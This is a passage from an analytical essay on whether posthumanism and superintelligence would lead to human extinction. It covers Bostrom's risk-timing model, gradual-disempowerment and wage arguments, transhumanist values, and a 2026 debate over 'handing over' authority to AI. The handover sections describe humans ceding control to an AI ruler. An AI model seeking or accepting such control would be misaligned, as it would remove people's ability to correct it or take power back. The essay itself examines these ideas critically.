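These remarks support Torres on one point, that Yudkowsky does not think the survival of our species matters more than anything else. They don't show that he wants anyone to die. People can clear a park by moving out of it, and he would let those already alive keep their human minds. All four remarks are Yudkowsky's, so they are weak evidence of what Soares thinks.

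The remark about children matters most for the promise that people may stay human. Yudkowsky raised a moral question and did not propose a ban. But if a society let people remain human and persuaded them all that having human children was wrong, f would be zero. The species would end with them, even though everyone had kept the right to decline.

Torres goes further and argues that our species would die out even if people could control a superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the people controlling it could tell it to protect those who stayed human. How long those humans lasted would then depend on how many children they had and how many of those children stayed human. Torres has a stronger point in asking what Yudkowsky and Soares would want people to tell it. They write that they don't want humanity to "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which leaves open what they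 would think of a replacement that wasn't bleak.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone but thinks it may be worth building anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

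He counts only the interests of people who are alive now. In his simplest model, they can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, he assumes that everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

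(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers made the machine safer. Waiting costs lives, because some of those alive now die each year before the cure arrives. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 after a successful one, and lets the risk of catastrophe fall at a steady rate r. It follows from his equations that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

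(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

At that point, another year of safety research would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by waiting. The starting risk isn't in the formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not how much risk they should finally accept, unless it is already below the threshold.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
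|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With slow progress, the model recommends a launch that would probably kill everyone.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by giving less weight to years in the far future, assuming that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and letting each extra year of life count for less than the one before. With all three changes, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait 8.4 years and accept a 21 per cent risk.

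He also supposes that safety research would go fastest just after engineers had a system capable of superintelligence, because they could then study the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, the risk that it kills everyone starts at 50 per cent, and the best pause is 1.3 years. On his assumptions, the risk would still be about 20 per cent when the pause ended.

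People who are old, sick or poor would gain more than others from an early launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the research into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

Olle Häggström, who was appalled by Bostrom's paper, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it leaves out future generations and does not address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying soon in return for a thousand-year life. The surgery comparison makes the consent problem worse for Bostrom, because a heart patient decides for himself, whereas a few companies or governments would decide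 about superintelligence for eight billion people.

In an internet forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people want things that years of healthy life don't measure, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a complicated ethics and wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He added that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

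Bostrom's reply to Kulveit reasonably defends doing the calculation, but it also means, as Bostrom himself says, that the calculation can't tell anyone what to do. The omission matters most for extinction. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His basic model therefore treats a one in five chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in five, although only the first can end the species and prevent all later generations.

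Bostrom's results also assume that nothing except superintelligence will cure ageing soon. If the system is five years away and the starting risk is 80 per cent, the best pause is 2.2 years. If ordinary medicine had by then cut death rates enough to give people a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the best pause would be 7.4 years, or 22 years if people also gave more weight to the distant future. Anyone who accepts his argument therefore has a strong reason to pay for research on ageing that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

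The benefits he describes don't require anyone to become a machine. He mentions uploading but doesn't rely on it, so the survivors of a successful launch could be biological humans with repaired bodies. At the death rate he assumes, ten billion of them would take about 32,000 years to dwindle to one person, even if none of them had children.

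## Whether biological humans would last beside posthumans

People with the repaired bodies that Bostrom describes could last for tens of thousands of years if nobody else wanted their land. Torres thinks posthumans would want it. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which humans remain alongside posthumans, from a "replacement view", in which posthumans take their place. Torres finds coexistence "totally implausible". If Torres is right, anyone working towards a posthuman world is working towards the replacement of humans, even if they don't intend it.

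### The argument from uselessness

Torres makes the case in a few sentences. Written out as premises, it looks like this:

1. Posthumans would run the world.
2. Humans would be useless to them, because posthumans would be better at science, work and politics.
3. Humans would go on using scarce resources that posthumans could put to other uses.
4. Those who run the world don't keep beings who are useless and in the way.

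It follows that biological humans would not last long. Torres gives them no more than "a brief moment" after the posthuman era begins.

Torres presents the last premise as a rhetorical question (why would posthumans keep us around?), but it needs an argument. In rich countries, people over 80 do almost no paid work and need a great deal of medical care, but nobody expects them to disappear, because they own houses, vote, and have children who love them. Whether humans could live beside posthumans depends on how much of this would still be true of humans. The word "keep" also implies that humans would need permission to exist, as pets do. Someone who owns a farm in a country that protects her title to it doesn't need her neighbours' permission to live there.

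The argument doesn't require posthumans to be cruel, so it applies to people who reject successionism as much as to those who welcome it. Unlike in extinction by voluntary conversion, the people who disappear are the ones who wanted to stay human. Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit have each described a process that might push them out without anyone intending it.

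### Selection among minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asks what would happen if future minds evolved under competition. Human genes change too slowly to matter here, but minds that run on computers could copy themselves in minutes, and those that earned the most could pay for the most copies. After enough rounds of copying, most minds would have the traits that help a mind gain resources and spend them on copying itself.

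Bostrom describes two ways competition among minds could go badly. People enjoy music, jokes and idle conversation, perhaps because such displays once showed mates and allies that a person had energy and wit to spare. If anyone could test a mind's abilities directly, the displays would be a waste of time, and minds that only worked would outcompete the others. Or minds might hand over one mental function after another to efficient standard modules until nothing conscious was left. Bostrom thinks only a single authority strong enough to govern the whole world could reliably prevent such outcomes, for example by taxing minds that care only about growth.

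Bostrom worries that posthumans might lose what makes life good, but fondness for humans could disappear in the same way. Suppose posthumans who spend a tenth of their yearly gains on looking after humans start with half of all posthuman wealth. If everyone else's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, theirs grows by 9 per cent, and their share falls to 29 per cent after one century and to 1 per cent after five.

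That calculation is too gloomy because eight billion people need a fixed amount of help, not a fixed share of the economy. Wealth growing at 9 per cent a year increases more than 5,000-fold in a century, so the cost of looking after people would soon be too small to slow down the posthumans who paid it. Competition would still favour posthumans that took human property over those that left it alone, so humans would be more likely to lose their property to competition than to lose posthuman support.

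### Wages when workers can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers how copying uploaded minds would affect pay. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered payment for a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy's wages would make its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can borrow the price of its hardware. As long as contract law pays more than she needs, she has reason to keep agreeing to more copies. Most uploads might refuse such offers, but copies of one willing lawyer are enough to push pay down to the least she will accept. Most other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than before.

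Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete for the job. If training costs $500,000 and is split among a million copies, each copy has to earn back 50 cents. A human lawyer has to earn back the whole cost of her own training and also pay for food.

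Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar argument about any AI that can do every job. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers (human or machine), K is capital such as factories, and W is land. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

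wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Investment can increase the number of workers (L) and the amount of capital (K), but not W. If workers and capital both grow s-fold, the wage changes by a factor of s^(−c). For example, if c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both cuts wages in half, so technology would have to become twice as productive to keep wages unchanged.

Barnett thinks technology might well keep wages from falling for many years, because the machines would also be doing research. But technology can't improve forever. At 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, productivity would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the shortage of land drives wages down.

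Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a floor under wages. When pay fell too low, workers died, and the survivors could ask for more. If machines can do all the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of powering a machine, which may be well below the price of a person's food. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he isn't predicting that they will starve.

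### The price of a field

This could lead to hunger without anyone wishing it, as in the following example, where all the numbers for the machine economy are assumptions. A hectare of solar panels yields 80 kilowatts on average, which runs 80 machine workers at one kilowatt each. Each worker earns $1,000 a year after all costs except land rent. Companies would therefore pay up to $80,000 a year to rent the hectare, and competition would push the rent close to that.

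One person's food comes from a fifth of a hectare, roughly the amount of cropland per person today. Matching the companies' offer to keep that land growing wheat costs $16,000 a year per person. American cropland now rents for about $400 a hectare a year, or $80 for the same fifth of a hectare.

A human worker can't earn $16,000 by working, because a machine that does her job needs only $1,000 for its land. Even if nobody dislikes her, the landlord of the farmer who feeds her gets a better offer for the land, and only shareholders in machine companies can afford food.

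Suppose the whole economy has grown a hundredfold and humans own 1 per cent of it. Their share equals the world's entire output today, or about $14,000 a year each if the population stays the same. That is far more than most people have ever lived on, but $2,000 less than the rent on the field. Whether humans can afford food therefore depends on what they own as well as how much. If they own the fields, the rising rent makes them richer, and they can always refuse the companies' offers and eat the wheat. If they own only shares in a software firm, they have to buy food at the price set by the machine economy.

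They would also have good reason to stop eating wheat, because plants turn only a small fraction of sunlight into food. A human body uses about 120 watts. If factories could make food from electricity at 10 per cent efficiency (another assumption), each person would need 1.2 kilowatts, and the land to generate it would cost $1,200 a year.

| Human share of the hundredfold economy | Yearly income per person | Left after renting a field | Left after renting land to power a food factory |
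|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,400 | −$14,600 | $200 |
| 1% | $14,000 | −$2,000 | $12,800 |
| 2% | $28,000 | $12,000 | $26,800 |
| 10% | $140,000 | $124,000 | $138,800 |

Humans could be useless and still live well on a small share of a large economy. Hanson expects this, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes humans living "comfortably on the margins" of a society of emulated minds, or ems. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, agrees that both human and robot wages would fall to subsistence, but expects people to consume far more than that because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

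Some people own none of these things, so an average of $14,000 would not help them. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, which would lose its value if Hanson's and Barnett's arguments are right.

Owners could also lose their land legally. Suppose land sells for 20 times its yearly rent and the government taxes it at 1 per cent of its value. The fifth of a hectare is then worth $320,000, and the tax is $3,200 a year. An owner who eats what she grows and has no other income will have to sell. Something similar happened to Native Americans after 1887, when the United States began dividing tribal land into private plots. By 1934 their holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government declared much of the land surplus and sold it, and many owners lost their plots to taxes, debt and fraud.

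Caplan doubts that ownership would protect people from every kind of machine. In another Econlib post, he predicts humans would stay in charge of machines with robot-like minds, but ems with human-like minds would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met. Because ems would live through years in a day, even a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up quickly. If ems ran a thousand times as fast as people, a 20-year generation would take about a week. With a 1 per cent chance of war in each generation, the chance of war within the first year would be about 40 per cent.

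### Institutions that stop needing people

Governments enforce ownership, so people's safety depends on governments having a reason to do so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people largely because they need people. People visibly steer a society by voting and shopping, but they also have influence because their work is needed. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government that treats its people badly enough loses revenue, and its police may refuse orders.

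If AI did all the work that states need people for, that need would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil money and so can ignore their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little to gain from educating people or listening to them, and an automated police force would not side with protesters. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, even if every system did just what its owner asked. Firms and countries that insisted on keeping humans involved would lose to competitors that didn't.

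The state could respond by taxing the machines and giving everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. In the land example, they would have replaced their own field with a payment that somebody else could stop.

Disempowerment by AI could be relative or absolute. In the relative kind, people grow richer while their share of the economy, and their influence over it, shrinks towards zero. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because supply chains for human goods are no longer worth maintaining. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this scenario as a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people being unable to afford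 to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by making sure that people's needs are met.

Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction. Their argument is more convincing about influence than about survival. Many people in history had no influence over their rulers, and most of them lived long enough to have children. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers usually needed these people's labour, but Norway shows that a state can draw part of its revenue from oil and still answer to its voters. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that the laws and habits a country has before machines take over the work matter a great deal.

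Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out people's reactions. The scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Jedlička therefore predicts that the approach of a technological singularity could by itself cause a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society works.

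This is a fair criticism, and political opposition to AI is already visible. But the criticism doesn't show that humans would be safe. Resistance might preserve human jobs and property, or it might start a conflict that humans lose. It would also have to succeed nearly everywhere, since a country that gave up AI on its own would fall behind the others. Jedlička claims only, and correctly, that there are more possible futures than the gradual scenarios allow.

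### Four replies to Torres

Economists often say that, because of comparative advantage, people would still have work even if machines were better at everything, which contradicts the premise that humans would be useless. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or mend 10 coats, while a person can write one report or mend five coats. The machine gives up ten reports for each coat it mends, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. Both gain if she mends coats and buys reports from the machine.

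The theory explains how to divide work, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will cover food. If an hour of machine time costs two cents and there are plenty of machines, they can mend coats for a fifth of a cent each, and nobody will pay the person more than a cent an hour. Barnett makes the same point in general terms. Horses are the standard cautionary example. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because a horse's work was no longer worth the price of its feed.

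Unlike horses, people can own things and trade with one another. Even if machines bought nothing from people, a human baker could still sell bread to a human teacher. But she would need an oven, a shop and wheat, and therefore land.

Torres's premise about scarce resources looks weaker once posthumans can leave the Earth and use the sunlight that misses it. They might also need little room. Hanson calculates that an upload could have a body seven millimetres tall and that billions of them could live in one high-rise building.

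Posthumans would mainly need power. Hanson's tiny uploads use 16 watts each, so a billion of them would need 16 gigawatts. At 80 kilowatts a hectare, that takes 200,000 hectares of solar panels, an area larger than Greater London. A population that copies itself will eventually fill any space available to it. If the machine economy doubled every year, it would go from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using all the light the Sun gives off in 31 years. Expanding into space would therefore only delay scarcity. The danger to biological humans is probably greatest early on, while it is cheaper to put solar panels on fields than in orbit.

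One reply to Torres is that posthumans who obeyed the law could not simply take what humans owned, so they would not run the world in the sense Torres's argument requires, which is being able to do as they please. Posthumans would want secure property for their dealings with each other, and a court that let the strong rob the weak would alarm any posthuman who might one day be weaker than its neighbours.

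Posthumans would have a reason to have property law, but not necessarily a reason to include humans in it. American settlers enforced contracts among themselves for centuries while breaking treaties with the Native peoples whose land they were taking. Young voters protect pensions partly because they expect to be old, whereas few posthumans would expect to become human. Law would protect humans better if they and posthumans used the same courts, banks and land registers from the start, so that nobody could cheat one group without damaging the system for the other.

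**Posthumans who value humans.** Some posthumans would have human parents or remember being human, and engineers might succeed in making machines that care about people. Posthumans in power would then not necessarily discard whatever is useless to them. People maintain cathedrals and care for old dogs even when they have no practical use for them, and the calculation in the land example suggests that keeping humans would take few resources.

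Torres expects ethics to weigh against keeping biological humans, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether they are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep. A posthuman could love the people it knew and still not want new ones to be born into bodies that ache and die. Posthumans who cared about humans would protect the species only if they also respected humans' wish to go on having human children. A minority of posthumans with that attitude would be enough if they could hold land for humans to live on and the other posthumans did not fight them for it.

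Given these replies, Torres's argument shows that humans could die out, but not that they would. Humans would quite likely be useless to posthumans, and scarcity may be likely too, at least for a while. But even useless and expensive humans could still survive if they owned enough and somebody reliably enforced their claim to it. Torres is right that good intentions don't guarantee this, but the claim that our species would "obviously" die out is too strong.

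### Survival without control

Humans could also survive but have no say in anything. In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should accept that outcome.

In *Handing over humanity*, published on 11 November, the writer Teslo describes a vision of success called "handover", in which humanity cedes control to a benevolent AI and people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She asks what democracy would mean there and when most of humanity is supposed to have consented.

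The essayist Scott Alexander had defended handoverism a few weeks before. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, explains that Alexander separates it from successionism because a "handoverist" puts human interests first and thinks that AI might serve them best by being in charge. According to Teslo, Alexander seems to favour a version in which people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Parekh also reports that Teslo, a newcomer relying on impressions rather than a survey, estimates that some such view is held by 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big companies and by a higher share of the people in core roles inside them.

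Two weeks later the dispute reached the companies' leaders. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the machine is clearly safer, refusing to let it drive is irrational. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", though he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

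Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei responded to the Axios report the day it appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender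 human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

The distinction between governing and doing tasks makes sense for a single task, since a computer can design a drug without taking away anyone's vote. It is harder to maintain across all tasks if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's influence comes from the work others need them to do. A country could automate its farms, tax offices and police one at a time, each for good reasons, without ever deciding to let AI govern. It would still hold elections, but the winners would have less and less reason to care about the voters. Altman and Wang face the same difficulty, since supporting human agency doesn't explain how people would keep it once nobody needed their labour.

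One possibility Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay, which Mills cites, crosses his own line. It is an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. People in such an economy might eat very well, but their food would depend on a judgement they could not overrule, so their position would be weaker than if they owned the field where it grew. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. It also reports his warning that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits, and that Anthropic's model Claude already wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September.

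Handing over power means deliberately accepting Torres's first premise and relying entirely on the ruler's goodwill. If that goodwill lasts, biological humans could last as long as the ruler does. If it faded, whether through competition or an unnoticed flaw, they would have no way to take the power back. People who keep control can also drive themselves extinct, but they can change course when they see it coming. Elon Musk has said that under superintelligence the human race will be "like pet Labradors", which number in the millions but whose owners control their breeding.

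## Whether transhumanist values already accept human extinction

Biological humans might one day survive only if posthumans think them worth keeping, much as Labradors are numerous because people like having them around. The first posthumans would probably get their values from the people who built them, or from the people they used to be. Several critics argue that transhumanists already see no particular reason to keep Homo sapiens, and so would accept its replacement whatever the technology made possible.

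### Intelligence as the highest good

Peters (2019), in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, says that transhumanists value intelligence above everything else and think evolution is progress towards more of it. He says these assumptions make them confident that "today's human will be superseded by tomorrow's posthuman".

Ray Kurzweil fits the description well. In a passage Peters quotes, he writes that the universe has the same purpose as our lives, "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge". Peters also quotes Max More, who wrote that human nature has no "claim on our allegiance" and is just one point along an evolutionary path. Written out, the reasoning Peters objects to is roughly this:

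1. The more intelligent a being is, the better.
2. Evolution produces more and more intelligent beings, and technology continues its work.
3. Posthumans will be more intelligent than humans.
4. So we should expect posthumans to supersede humans, and be glad of it.

The conclusion doesn't follow. As in the utilitarian case for self-extinction, the first premise is only a reason to add better beings, unless humans take up room that posthumans need or only the best beings should exist. The history of life doesn't support the conclusion either, since bacteria have existed for more than three billion years and still outweigh all animals combined many times over.

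Also, not all transhumanists hold the first premise. Bostrom lists health and emotion alongside cognition, and Pearce cares most about ending suffering.

Peters would put love at the top instead. He compares transhumanists to the Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements who thought that ignorance cut people off from God and that knowledge would save them. Christians answered that the fault lies in the will, since people who know what is right still do evil. More intelligence would then give evil more power. That is a good reason to be wary of a superintelligence, but putting love first doesn't protect humans from replacement. If engineers could build a more loving species, the same four steps would lead to the same conclusion, because the danger comes from valuing people by how much of any given quality they have.

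Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Jewish thought whom Peters quotes, makes the harsher charge that transhumanists plan to make the human species obsolete because they regard it as a form of life that "has no right to exist". Many transhumanists do think the human body is badly designed, but that doesn't imply that humans have no right to exist.

The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* calls Moravec, Kurzweil, and the co-authors Gregory Paul and Earl Cox "extinctionists". Paul and Cox sum up the human dilemma as "First we suffer, then we die." They expect a better competitor to crowd out humanity, which they say would end "only its physical existence as a biological life form". They can say this calmly because they don't think humanity's value depends on its biology.

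The essay describes a slippery slope from improving human life to redesigning human beings and then to abolishing them. It argues that people slide down this slope because their faith in evolution makes them more loyal to an imagined future than to an imperfect present. Moravec seems to have reached the last stage. But vaccination also improves human life, and most people who have been vaccinated have not moved on to redesigning human beings.

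### Humans as a stage in becoming divine

In *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that Kurzweil and others who hope to surpass humanity draw, knowingly or not, on *theosis*, the Christian teaching that people can become godlike. Luther wrote in 1515 that "God becomes man, in order that man should become God."

Hegel, who had studied theology, turned this into a philosophy of history. He thought God, or *Geist* (spirit), becomes fully conscious only through human beings, as they come to understand nature and live freely. Kurzweil adds another stage, in which humans build posthumans, who fill the universe with intelligence until it wakes up. He calls this "about as close to God as I can imagine".

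| | Who becomes godlike | How | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Luther | Redeemed people | Through God's grace | God raises them with transfigured bodies |
| Hegel | Spirit, which knows itself in humanity | Through history | Humanity remains, though history crushes many individuals |
| Kurzweil | Posthumans | Through technology | Unclear |

Kurzweil's version of the story, unlike the first two, can end without human beings, and Zimmerman says only that the fate of Homo sapiens is "a daunting question". He reports that most of the writers he discusses would think it tragic if posthumans did away with humanity, but that more than a few say without nostalgia that evolution is indifferent to what came before.

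Zimmerman also worries about what people might do for such a cause. Hegel excused the great figures of history for trampling "many an innocent flower". Somebody who believed that the whole universe was waiting to wake up might feel entitled to harm many innocent people. Zimmerman notes that people have often committed atrocities when they were sure they were doing God's will.

Kurzweil could answer that he expects evolution to bring more beauty, creativity and love as well as more intelligence, so nobody could serve its purpose by killing people. This answer only partly helps, since people have also killed for the sake of a loving God. Still, Zimmerman shows only that Kurzweil leaves the question open. That is a reasonable cause for alarm, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil wants biological humans gone.

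### Diversity without humans

Rubin (2008) argues in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* that transhumanists' belief in diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction". In Rubin's account, transhumanists begin by promising health, happiness and long life, but fall back on choice and diversity because they can't say what these goods would mean to a posthuman. Transhumanists might say that they have no single plan and want people to choose for themselves, but Rubin argues that this leaves humans no safer.

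He is only half right about diversity. Someone who values variety for its own sake has a reason to want biological humans to continue, just as someone who loves the variety of languages has a reason to want Welsh to continue. Valuing freedom of choice doesn't provide the same reason, because people could be free to remain human even if nobody chose to.

Rubin expects very few people would choose to remain human. Transhumanists tend to describe their opponents as irrational, Luddites or lovers of death, so he asks "what mature, rational decision could be made to remain human?" Transhumanists also argue that competition makes the technology impossible to stop, and the same competition would push people to enhance themselves. Rubin compares the continuum of enhancement they predict to television in the United States. When he was writing, few Americans had a large plasma screen, but nearly everyone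 had some kind of television, and the people who refused on principle were a tiny, isolated minority.

Rubin's most serious argument concerns children. The edition of the transhumanist FAQ he examines says that parents arguably have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective methods to make a future child as healthy as possible. It leaves that responsibility to parents' consciences, but would let the law stop them from making a genetic change to a child that would "drastically curtail its options in life". Rubin points out that refusing a child a necessary blood transfusion can already count as neglect. If enhancement opened up enough new options, refusing to enhance a child might come to look like neglect too.

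The FAQ would forbid a harmful change, whereas Rubin is describing a refusal to make any change. The law sometimes treats the two alike, as the transfusion case shows, but there the child might die. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, even though this narrowed the children's options. So Rubin's prediction is possible rather than likely. If it came true, however, the right to stay human would last for one generation, because a community that wasn't allowed to raise unenhanced children would end when its adults died.

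Rubin also found that the movement had become less frank. The first version of the FAQ admitted that posthumans without human-friendly laws or a suitable moral code might "take actions that would entail the extinction of the human species". The second called the worry overblown and compared posthumans to tall people, who could enslave short people but don't. Rubin thinks this is an odd example because some parents already get growth hormone for short children, in effect trying to reduce the number of short people without enslaving anyone.

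He concedes that none of this can prove that a successful transhumanism would end in human extinction.

### Torres's single charge

Torres thinks people who want to become posthuman and people who want to build machines that take over disagree only about which replacement for humans is best. Torres therefore calls both groups pro-extinctionist.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have also grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Cosmists hope to spread minds through space, and longtermists think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Torres and Gebru argue that these movements share members, funders and ideas, some of which go back to eugenics.

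The charge of pro-extinctionism rests on an inference:

1. These people want a world run by posthumans.
2. Biological humans would not last long in such a world.
3. So these people want a world without biological humans.

The second premise is open to doubt, because humans might keep their property and the protection of the law. But even if it were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A couple who buy a house on a flood plain because they believe it is safe don't want a flood. Torres could fairly say that people who promise coexistence are mistaken or haven't thought hard enough about it. But somebody who accepts the second premise and still pursues a posthuman future is at least willing to tolerate extinction.

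The two groups also disagree about whether anyone has to die, not only about the replacement. Kurzweil thinks the same people would still be alive after uploading, so biological humans could disappear without anyone dying. He may be wrong about that, but unlike someone who wants machines to inherit an empty Earth, he does not think anyone has to die.

Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024, objected that the TESCREAL label groups together people with very different views. Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI, while supporters of e/acc, the nearest modern relative of cosmism, want to build it as fast as possible. An effective altruist who spends a tenth of her income on mosquito nets may have no opinion about posthumans. Although the label is a reasonable guide to who read the same mailing lists in the 1990s, it is a poor guide to what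 any of them would do if they could switch on a superintelligence.

### Two Vatican texts

In 2026 the Vatican published two texts that criticise transhumanists and posthumanists for their attitude to human beings. The first was *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, by the International Theological Commission, a group of Catholic theologians. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* describes transhumanists as people who want to perfect the human body and mind, and calls their hope of technological immortality "both naive and arrogant". It says posthumanism in the strict sense "starts from a radical devaluation of the human", because posthumanists doubt that there is any human form worth preserving.

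The commission regards the wish to go beyond oneself as part of human nature, but it objects when going beyond means "the replacement or suppression of the human". It argues that if people are acceptable only on condition that they become more perfect, one might wonder "whether the current human condition still has a right to exist". It also fears a division between an enhanced elite and "a primitive, pre-technological humanity ultimately doomed for extinction".

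Against this, the commission cites the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that people should act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of an authentically human life on earth". This gives people a reason to keep humanity going that doesn't depend on how clever or happy humans are. The commission's own reason is religious. It wants humanity "respected as a gift from God and not replaced".

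In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical dated 15 May, Pope Leo XIV (2026) compares transhumanism and posthumanism to an archipelago, with many separate islands in one sea of shared assumptions. He says that if we treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, "it becomes easier to accept that some lives are less useful". He adds that people may then begin to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest for the sake of the species.

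This claim is about psychology, and history gives it some support. Zimmerman recalls that Americans used eugenics to justify sterilising people they considered unfit. But people who want to remove a limitation don't inevitably devalue those who have it. Most doctors who try to prevent blindness don't think blind people matter less.

Leo welcomes technology that relieves suffering, but he writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Because he includes "surpassed", his objection goes well beyond extinction. A few posthumans living peacefully beside eight billion humans would replace nobody, but they would surpass us in the sense he seems to mean. He says Christians also hope to become "more than human", but through God's grace.

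Both texts treat two kinds of posthumanism as one. The posthumanists Leo describes challenge the idea that humans are the centre of everything, and the more radical of them also look forward to "a new evolutionary stage". Academic posthumanists such as Ferrando and Herbrechter share that challenge but reject the hope for a new evolutionary stage, so a reader who relied on the Vatican might wrongly attribute that hope to them.

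### A deeper species, and dignity

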